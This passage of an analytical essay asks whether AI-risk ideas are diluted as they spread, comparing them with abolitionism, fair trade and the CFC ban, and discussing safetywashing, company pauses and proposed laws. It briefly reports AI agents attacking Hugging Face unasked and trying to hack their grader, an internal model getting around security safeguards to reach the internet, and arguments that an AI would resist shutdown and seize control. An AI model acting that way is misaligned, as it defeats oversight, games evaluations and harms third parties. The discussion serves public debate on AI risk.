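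Article 5.3 is the clearest case for keeping opponents out of rule-setting. The Montreal Protocol did nearly the opposite: engineers from affected industries served on its technical panels. They knew which substitutes would work, which probably helped governments move faster. The difference may be whether a company can survive meeting the demand. DuPont could sell other chemicals, but a tobacco company that fully accepted the campaigners' aim would have to stop selling cigarettes. The dye factory is more like DuPont, since it can treat its waste and still make dye.

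The last condition is that part of the movement keeps defending the strict version of the demand. Heyrick and the women's societies are evidence for this, but Stallman and his allies have defended their version for decades without persuading most users of open source software, and the strictest fair trade label has remained small. Unlike these groups, the Birmingham women had leverage because the organisation they wanted to change needed their money.

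## What has happened to AI risk ideas as they spread

British campaigners could tell when a law fell short of "immediate abolition" because the phrase had a fairly definite meaning. Ideas about catastrophic risk from AI are harder to track as they spread. By the end of 2022, most of the people who had developed these ideas agreed that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent this. But they disagreed about what AI developers should do.

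### Two shared claims and a disputed demand

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for the danger of AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, because being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which ones a system has. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. If it were much more capable than people and its goal conflicted with theirs, it would have both the motive and the ability to take control.

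The computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed the simpler problem that a machine maximising what its instructions mention will often push everything else to an extreme. If the dye factory's owner told such a machine to make dye as cheaply as possible and forgot to mention the river, it would dump all the waste there.

People who warned about AI risk disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and how it would happen. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. By 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, expected the first sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thought people might instead lose control gradually as they handed more decisions to machines.

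The second claim was that researchers hadn't solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Yudkowsky thought every available method would fail once systems became much smarter than people, while others expected ordinary research on existing models to make substantial progress. Even the optimists thought most of the work remained.

The demand that developers wait until AI was shown to be safe had much less support. Many people worried about AI thought that asking companies to stop was hopeless, or would give the lead to less careful developers. Some decided to build the technology themselves. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he helped found OpenAI that December. As late as December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Let's think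 about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing down too quickly.

The demand for a pause became famous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment risks of those early models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

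A fair baseline therefore includes both claims but only a weak form of the demand, that nobody should build a machine that could overpower humanity before knowing how to control it. Every leading AI company has diluted the idea by the standards of the movement's strictest members, but it is much less clear that any has by the standards of the members who went to work at those companies. Co-optation is also difficult to identify because people who shared the movement's fears founded some of the companies, so the companies aren't simply its opponents.

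### What the public took from the warning

Surveys suggest that many people have heard the warning but worry more about other things. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In mid-2025, 43% of a much smaller sample were, so two years of publicity seem to have made little difference.

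A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 found higher figures for other harms. About 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Results from different polls aren't strictly comparable, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi asked about both kinds of harm in a single study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain were much more worried about immediate harms than about AI destroying humanity.

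The demand seems to be more popular with the public than it was with proponents before 2023. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. But the institute campaigns for this position, and the figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe and controllable with people who oppose it outright. Respondents could also agree without committing to any action.

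None of these questions measures what people think the danger is. Someone who worries about human extinction may be imagining a robot army from a film, and might be reassured by a law against armed robots. So the surveys show that the fear has spread, but not that the argument behind it has. They also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

### The danger according to company heads

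In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They adopted the claim about danger, but the statement didn't rule out anything their companies were doing, and all three went on building more powerful systems.

Amodei has since become more specific. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That prediction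 could turn out to be wrong, so it has more content than the 2023 statement.

Amodei rejects the strongest claims about AI risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. Critics replied that a high estimate of the risk isn't wrong just because some sensational people share it. Amodei also wrote that the original argument rests on a hidden assumption, that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on *on the adolescence of technology*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objected that proponents had carefully argued for this conclusion.

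The claim that the problem is unsolved has changed more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on AI developers' choices, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." The older claim was that nobody knew which choices those were. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't think careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones.

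This could be either dilution or learning. Researchers now have capable models to study, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and they may have learned that alignment is easier than the pessimists feared. We could tell more easily if both sides had agreed beforehand on a measure of progress, like the count of trout in the river. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that alignment remains unsolved.

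### How "safety" got broader

The movement began to dilute its own vocabulary around 2015, according to David Krueger, an AI researcher who has long worked on extinction risk. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, his account as a participant, he argues that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety", which also covered ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, to make their concern look legitimate. This partly worked. When Krueger joined the British government's AI safety institute, its other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a term people had popularised to fight the dilution. "AI safety" has since become shorthand for extinction risk again in some circles, though it still covers much else. More recently, Krueger says, the Trump administration and technology interests attacked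 "safety" by associating it with "wokeness", and some people switched to "AI security".

A broad term makes safetywashing easier, which means presenting work or products as reducing AI risk when they do little or nothing to reduce it. Scholl compared it to the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly reserve, which cost little to maintain but appeared in advertisements worth millions. His AI example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He said he knew its plans only from its website. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, so Scholl may have coined it independently.

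Safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. An inspector can measure a factory's pollution, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a piece of research lowers the risk of extinction. An accusation of safetywashing can also be unfair. A researcher who finds the extinction argument unconvincing and works on reducing bias in hiring software instead can honestly claim to be making AI safer.

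Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, tested part of the problem by studying benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

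| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automated attempts to get harmful answers | -28.4% |
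| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks measured much the same thing as those tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that the same was true of around half of the safety benchmarks. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

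Because of the high correlations, a better score is poor evidence of any safety work beyond what would have happened anyway. The properties still matter, since a truthful model is better than one that repeats falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The results describe models from 2024 and mostly concern single answers or short conversations, while the Hugging Face attack involved many agents working together. The negative correlations are probably the more lasting warning, because they show that greater capability can increase some dangers while improving the scores that companies like to report.

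Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens in three ways. Companies do it for public relations, researchers do it to win grants, and people assume that anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be safety work. Only the first closely resembles corporate greenwashing. In the other two, the movement's own money and reputation encourage the dilution. For example, "scalable oversight" originally meant supervising systems too advanced for people to check, but Ren and colleagues found that people increasingly used it for methods that make models better at mathematics.

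Benchmark designers can't easily prevent this by explaining how to use their tests. The designers of one bias test included an easier version only for comparison, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported scores on the easier version as a safety result. Ren and colleagues therefore asked developers of new safety tests to publish how closely the scores track capability.

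Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analysed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Mentions of "safe" or "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, while "ethics" and related words appeared only seven times in 2024. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used a form of the word "ethics" in the text. Wilfley and colleagues accuse the company of ethics-washing, or using ethics to help its reputation rather than to limit what it does, though changes in a company's language are harder to interpret than to count.

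Their counts show that the word "safety" spread, but not what it ruled out. A word can also change meaning completely while staying in use. OpenAI's articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for how a program chooses its actions, and only later to mean rules and government. The phrases around "safety" changed too, from "concrete safety problem" early on to "safety testing" and "safety check" in 2025. Wilfley and colleagues see "safety" becoming a signal of compliance. That would be dilution if people came to think a system is safe once it has passed the checks, but the phrases could equally describe a company that had started doing the checks.

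### The charge that AI safety serves the companies

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that "safety" draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and companies use the word for systems that do nothing visibly wrong. If an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her race but doesn't explain its decision, she can't prove what happened, and people can go on calling the system safe. He thinks the label could therefore give a "veneer" of safety to discriminatory policing software or to systems that keep gig workers' pay low.

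Deepak P. also argues that talk of AI safety has already influenced the European Union's AI law. The 2021 draft mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, but a December 2023 press release said the law would ensure that AI itself "is safe". This is weak evidence because it compares a draft law with a press release, and the same sentence in the press release also promised respect for fundamental rights. The final law also treats hiring software as high-risk.

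Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But time and money are more limited than worry, and the study doesn't show how lawmakers and funders divide them.

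A related charge is that the warnings are good for business, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and strict rules could keep out competitors. Those benefits would not make the warnings false. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that his November essay was his first major one since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposes would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, not smaller companies, which counts against the idea that he wants to keep out new competitors.

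Despite their quarrels, Deepak P. and the people worried about extinction both think that "safety" now rules out too little, though each wants it to rule out something the other considers less urgent. Neither is satisfied when a company calls a system safe merely because it is reliable.

### From pausing to pacing

In 2026, company promises about stopping have changed more than the claims about danger. Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic retreated openly from the demand to pause. It changed the written policy instead of quietly ignoring it, and the date and reason were public, so this isn't decoupling. However, critics could no longer hold the company to the promise.

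In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Amodei took up the phrase in September and wrote that companies must slow improvements in their models' capabilities. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies time to align and safeguard their models and letting outsiders confirm the results. His plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and those countries would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

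"Pacing" rules out much less than the 2023 letter did, since a company can pace itself and still train a more powerful model every few months. People who use the new word for the letter's demand are diluting that demand. Amodei isn't a clear case of this, because he never supported the demand and has moved towards it, from thinking that a pause made little sense to asking his own industry to slow down. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

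Part of his proposal comes close to the original demand. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain capability level couldn't advance or go on sale until its developer had shown that it had specific safety properties. OpenAI proposed something similar a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

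Neither proposal gives numbers for its limits. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. OpenAI describes its limits as "evolving". *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The Edinburgh abolitionists objected to "earliest practicable period" for much the same reason. But nobody could sensibly fix every threshold for machines that don't exist yet, and an agency that set its own thresholds could make the demand quite strict. So far the companies have adopted the form of the demand, and its strictness will depend on who sets the thresholds.

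On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. That makes decoupling easy, because companies can sign the accord without changing what they do. It is too early to say whether they have followed it, though Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

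The evaluators raise the same problem as the campaign's seats on the river board. They would see Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, with some limits for confidentiality and security. Anthropic therefore seems to be asking for their advice much more than using their reputation. But they couldn't stop a training run. If they published a serious objection and Anthropic carried on, its critics would at least know about the objection.

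### What the companies have given up

Decisions that put the companies at a disadvantage are stronger evidence of adoption. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. This is the demand in practice, except that OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

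These decisions did change the company's conduct, but they are weaker evidence of its beliefs. A carmaker that finds faulty brakes also stops deliveries, and it needs no theory about the future of cars to do so. The movement demanded that developers wait for evidence of safety even when nothing has gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay fits that demand better. The company postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay gives up about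 half its lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in November it delayed its own training. This is almost the reverse of decoupling, since its practice came closer to the demand after the formal promise was gone. But a voluntary act is harder to rely on than a promise, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued during the six-week delay, and outsiders can't tell how much of that time the company would have needed anyway. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but calls the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

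A second measure shows how far voluntary action falls short of what Amodei thinks is necessary. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help. After training a model that advances the field, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. For other companies and his own, he wants a law that would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days if a model is much more capable than earlier ones. If a company trained such a model every three months, the waits would compare like this:

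| Waiting period | Share of a 91-day cycle |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic now) | 15% |
| 60 days (proposed minimum) | 66% |
| 90 days (upper end of the initial range) | 99% |

A 14-day wait would leave the new model available for this research for most of the cycle, while a 90-day wait would leave almost no time before its successor arrived. The company could still use its older models during the wait. The gap between 14 and 60 days isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make them all wait. OpenAI has the same worry, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it wants common standards so that companies that take more time over safety aren't at a disadvantage.

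A binding law would therefore be the best evidence that the demand has survived. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The United States has no such federal law, and states have acted first with narrower ones, including an audit law in Illinois. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. The American organic standard, by contrast, bars certifiers from setting stricter requirements for their own seals.

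Anthropic's delay should be easier to judge early in 2027. Amodei says the company will extend it if progress on security is unsatisfactory by January. If Anthropic then publishes the standard it was trying to meet and lets its evaluators say whether it succeeded, it will have waited for evidence of safety. If it resumes training in January without doing this, outsiders will know only that it waited six weeks.

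## Whether the comparison with other movements holds for AI risk

People who would rather keep AI risk ideas within a small community often point to what happened to other movements. Their argument needs five premises:

1. AI risk ideas are valuable because of specific content that a weaker version lacks.
2. Popularization causes ideas to lose such content.
3. The loss is hard to reverse.
4. AI risk ideas resemble the ideas that became diluted more than those that survived.
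5. Staying small is therefore better.

Few people defend all five together, and some well-known critics of a popular movement are mainly worried about something other than dilution.

### Whether a weaker version still helps

Some ideas do a lot of good even in a crude form. A shopper who thinks "organic" just means fewer pesticides still pays farmers to use fewer pesticides. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that laws on the most advanced AI may be different, because a second-best law could do more harm than good.

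He gives an example in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026. Politicians can easily put strict rules on models companies release to the public. But the scenarios that frighten him most involve models companies use only internally, which thieves could steal or developers could lose control of. A law that makes release difficult and ignores internal use would encourage companies to keep their best models internal, which could increase the danger.

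However, crude public concern has already helped to stop a law opposed by many people who worry about AI. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Artists in Nashville, populist conservatives and people who feared extinction all objected for different reasons, without needing to agree on what alignment is, and 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a mass movement could also help to pass new laws, by making strict rules politically possible while experts write them.

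Leicht doubts that this would work. A politician who wants to please voters who "want AI regulation" can choose among many laws, and most of them do little about catastrophic risk. He also observes that the groups that defeated the moratorium agree on little about what Congress should do instead. Crude concern seems much better at blocking a bad law than at producing a precise one. The comments on the draft American organic standard fit this pattern, since they got sewage sludge removed from the rule but didn't get small farms written into it.

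The value of a weak law also depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose five companies are each building very powerful AI systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A weak law halves that chance, and a strict one cuts it to 1%. The second column shows the effect of the same laws if each company's chance would be 90% without one.

| Rule | Total risk if each company's chance is 10% | Total risk if each company's chance is 90% |
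|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Weak rule for all five | 23% | 95% |
| Strict rule for four, none for the fifth | 14% | 90% |
| Strict rule for all five | 5% | 5% |

Someone who accepts the 10% figure should be glad of the weak rule, because it removes almost half of the total risk, but someone who accepts 90% will think it achieves almost nothing. So two people can agree about what a law contains and disagree about whether it was a useful compromise. The companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake, so their risks aren't really independent, but the disagreement remains.

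The premise probably holds for laws that need technical detail and for people who think the danger is very high, but it is weaker for everyone else.

### Whether popularity does the damage

The best recent evidence that popularity dilutes AI risk ideas is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would ban the construction of data centres, where companies train and run AI, until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, that AI be "safe and effective", that the public share in the economic gains and that AI not raise electricity prices.

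Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it, Sanders talked at length about human extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. The Washington Times (2026) described the safeguards that had to come first under the bill as protection for workers, privacy and the environment.

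The original idea is still in the bill. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes Sanders's summary of an export clause that would ban sales of advanced American chips to countries without laws to protect people from, among other things, "AI safety concerns and existential risks". But a future Congress could satisfy the main condition with almost any law it chose to call a safety law.

Other pauses have gone further, with even less connection to AI safety. According to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), New York has stopped issuing permits for the largest data centres for a year, and the governor of Texas has frozen approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit. New York's pause will end whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe. In a July poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data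 centre in their community. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* counts data centre moratorium proposals in at least 12 state legislatures, and says Sanders is one of the few politicians to justify one on AI safety grounds.

Opposition to data centres doesn't always dilute concern about extinction from AI. A woman who doesn't want a data centre behind her daughter's school never held that concern, so she can't have weakened it. The concern is diluted if people who do hold it start to count her victory as theirs. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that the companies may even welcome the focus on data centres, because they can withstand losing many building projects while the larger issue gets less attention.

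Ideas can also be co-opted or diluted for reasons other than popularity. Trade associations and large buyers weakened the organic and fair trade standards, mostly through committees and Congress rather than by confusing the public. AI risk ideas also ran into problems while few people had heard of them. Researchers had already broadened the meaning of "safety" by about 2015, and Transformer notes that Bostrom's warning about superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

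Small expert groups have also struggled with legislation. In 2024 they backed SB 1047, a California bill that applied only to very large or expensive models. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The leading AI companies opposed it and the governor vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* concludes from this that moderation gained the bill's supporters nothing. New York's RAISE Act did become law, but in a weakened version, as Leicht notes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*.

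Defenders of the premise can correctly reply that a veto isn't dilution, since SB 1047 failed with its content intact and everyone can still read what it would have required. Even so, people who wanted the bill's audits didn't get them.

Leicht himself gives a better example of experts and officials losing precision without a mass movement. He says the federal government's 2026 approach to AI concentrates far too much on cyberattacks, because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Early access to such a model lets defenders fix their software before attackers can use the model. Early access would help much less against a model that designs diseases, since nobody could stockpile vaccines for all of them. A few worried officials seem to have generalised from one vivid case, much as the public might have.

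Popularization is therefore another way an idea can lose its content, and perhaps a major one. The cases don't support the stronger claim that ideas keep their content until they become popular.

### Whether people can recover what they lose

Leicht thinks movements find it hard to change direction because people join for a specific demand. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different complaints behind a single policy, but they couldn't easily have moved together to another issue, and support for the UK Independence Party was weak after the referendum. An AI movement that formed around a ban on data centres might have the same trouble moving to a rule about training.

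The British antislavery movement is a counterexample, because its members replaced a gradual demand with an immediate one. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the abolitionists' success should give his movement hope. They too faced a practice that was deeply embedded in the economy and very expensive to end. But Transformer adds that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the trade, and about thirty more before slavery itself ended. By contrast, governments strengthened the weak 1987 agreement on CFCs within five years.

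People can evidently recover lost content, but doing so may take longer than AI risk allows. Campaigners could improve a vague first law later if dangerous systems are thirty years away, but if those systems are two years away, the first law may be the only one passed in time to matter. The premise therefore depends more on forecasts about AI than on the history of movements.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, worries about a different kind of lasting damage. In his talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He also blamed them for laws that now obstruct clean energy and for opposition to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He told his audience to discount his claims by about 20% and credited the movement with directing money to solar power. A commenter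 objected that coal, oil and gas companies were already causing climate change. This seems a fair correction, since blocking an alternative to fossil fuels can make the problem worse without being its original cause.

Even the milder version of Ngo's claim is a serious charge, but it isn't about dilution. Opponents of nuclear power kept their demand clear for decades, which was a problem if the demand was wrong. The lesson of Ngo's comparison for AI campaigners is therefore almost the opposite of the dilution argument's, because anything that protects a demand from dilution also makes it harder to correct.

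People still disagree about whether the demand for a pause is right. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes much of his case, summarises him as arguing that the present situation is better than we had reason to expect, partly because liberal democracies control the supply chain and no single developer dominates, and that stopping now and starting again later would exchange these conditions for unknown ones. Someone who agrees with Leicht has no reason to regret it if "pause" comes to mean something milder.

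### How far AI risk resembles the diluted cases

Five conditions seemed to help demands survive in other movements, though each had exceptions. AI risk ideas clearly meet one of them.

| Condition | A case where it helped | AI risk ideas in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no test | Ending the production of CFCs | Partly met: a company either trains a model or doesn't, but no agreed test shows that a model is safe |
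| One body controls the definition | The Open Source Initiative | Not met: each company, institute and campaign uses "safe" in its own way |
| Independent verification | Scientists who detected banned CFC emissions | Partly met: Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators, who can't stop a training run |
| Opponents kept out of rule-setting | The tobacco treaty's Article 5.3 | Not met: the companies propose the rules and sign the agreements |
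| A group that defends the strict version | The women's antislavery societies | Met: PauseAI and others, though companies don't depend on them for money |

On this count AI risk looks more like fair trade than like the ban on CFCs. But antislavery had no single body in charge of its definition, so a low score doesn't prove much. AI risk also differs from all the earlier cases in ways a table of conditions leaves out.

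Scientists can measure carbon emissions in tonnes, so people who disagree about climate policy can still agree that a country missed its target. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI this way, which makes dilution more likely because a company can call its model safe without making a claim an inspector could disprove. Leicht adds that campaigners might celebrate a false success, such as a company's decision to keep its most advanced models for internal use.

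Another difference is that some of the people who developed the ideas now run or work for the AI companies. Some founded them because they expected somebody else to build AI less safely. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told a survey of experts that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something had gone wrong. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* suggests that safety researchers and AI developers are close because many in both groups want the same technological utopia and think advanced AI is the best tool for reaching it. Environmentalists and oil executives have no such shared goal.

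Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, thinks campaigners shouldn't trust industry. He cites Exxon, which he says knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels, and complains that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race. The comparison with Exxon is imperfect, as the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. His conclusion may still hold, because a company that admits the danger can have too much influence over the remedy, and its honesty may make people less careful about the remedy. The CFC case is some evidence against his view, since industry engineers helped governments find substitutes.

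A strict rule should be easier to enforce in AI than in organic farming, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, while the organic standard has to cover thousands of farms. But a few rich companies can also organise quickly. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. The AI companies might resemble DuPont, which could stop making one product and sell another, because they could keep selling today's models while they waited for evidence about the next ones. If that evidence never came, they would be closer to the tobacco companies.

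AI also has no consumer label for products that lower the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how one could work. Someone who buys fair trade coffee knows that a farmer gets a little more money, but choosing the more careful AI company barely changes the risk to humanity, and any benefit is shared with everyone who chose the other one. Careful companies therefore can't expect to fund their caution by charging more. The organic and fair trade cases are less relevant than they first appear, because companies weakened those ideas largely by gaining influence over a label. The antislavery and CFC cases, in which campaigners needed a law or treaty, are probably closer.

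Short timescales also change which kind of dilution matters. Inflation took twenty years to erode the real value of the minimum coffee price. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, such slow erosion may hardly matter, but a single bad definition in a major law could matter a great deal.

AI risk therefore partly resembles the movements whose ideas were diluted. The resemblance is strongest where "safe" is as hard to define as "sustainable", and weakest where the earlier ideas depended on shoppers.

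### Whether staying small would be safer

Leicht mainly fears that neighbouring causes would capture an AI safety movement. He says that environmental and labour groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks", so they will win when the coalition has to choose. Sanders's data centre bill gives this fear some support.

Politicians pay attention to 5,000 protesters because they take them as a sign of what many other voters think. Leicht also worries that politicians may stop if they learn that wealthy donors built the protest, and that moderate groups could suffer for what radicals do. Research suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but Leicht doubts that people will distinguish between AI groups that share the same funders.

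This last worry became more concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but no open movement can fully control who joins its chat server. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people overrate the danger of a backlash, but makes an exception for violence.

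Leicht recommends that experts work alongside narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on employment. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. In 2026 he added that policy experts should try to keep questions that need great precision out of the headlines for a while. He admits that this delays the public's say and that the democratic objection worries him a lot. He answers that elected officials should have a chance to produce something first, and voters can then judge them on it.

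Transformer argues for a broader base because the AI safety community, by working behind closed doors, left a vacuum that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and organised constituencies will shape the result. The article cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. A cause that ranks last has little to lose by joining a coalition, but it is also poorly placed to influence what the coalition asks for.

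Another weakness of Leicht's plan is that his narrow groups may depend on other people to build the popular movement he advises against. He warns companies that if they refuse all compromise, they will drive their critics towards populism and get harsher laws later, and he wants experts to use that prospect to get a deal. This only works if the companies believe a popular movement could form. If everyone took his advice, they would have less to fear and less reason to make the deal.

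Ngo expects the number of people involved to grow anyway, because more people will start to worry about AI safety as AI becomes more powerful, as several leading AI scientists already have. Perhaps half of them will then be making things worse, and no one will know which half. The people who hold these ideas today can't keep others from forming opinions about AI by choosing not to recruit.

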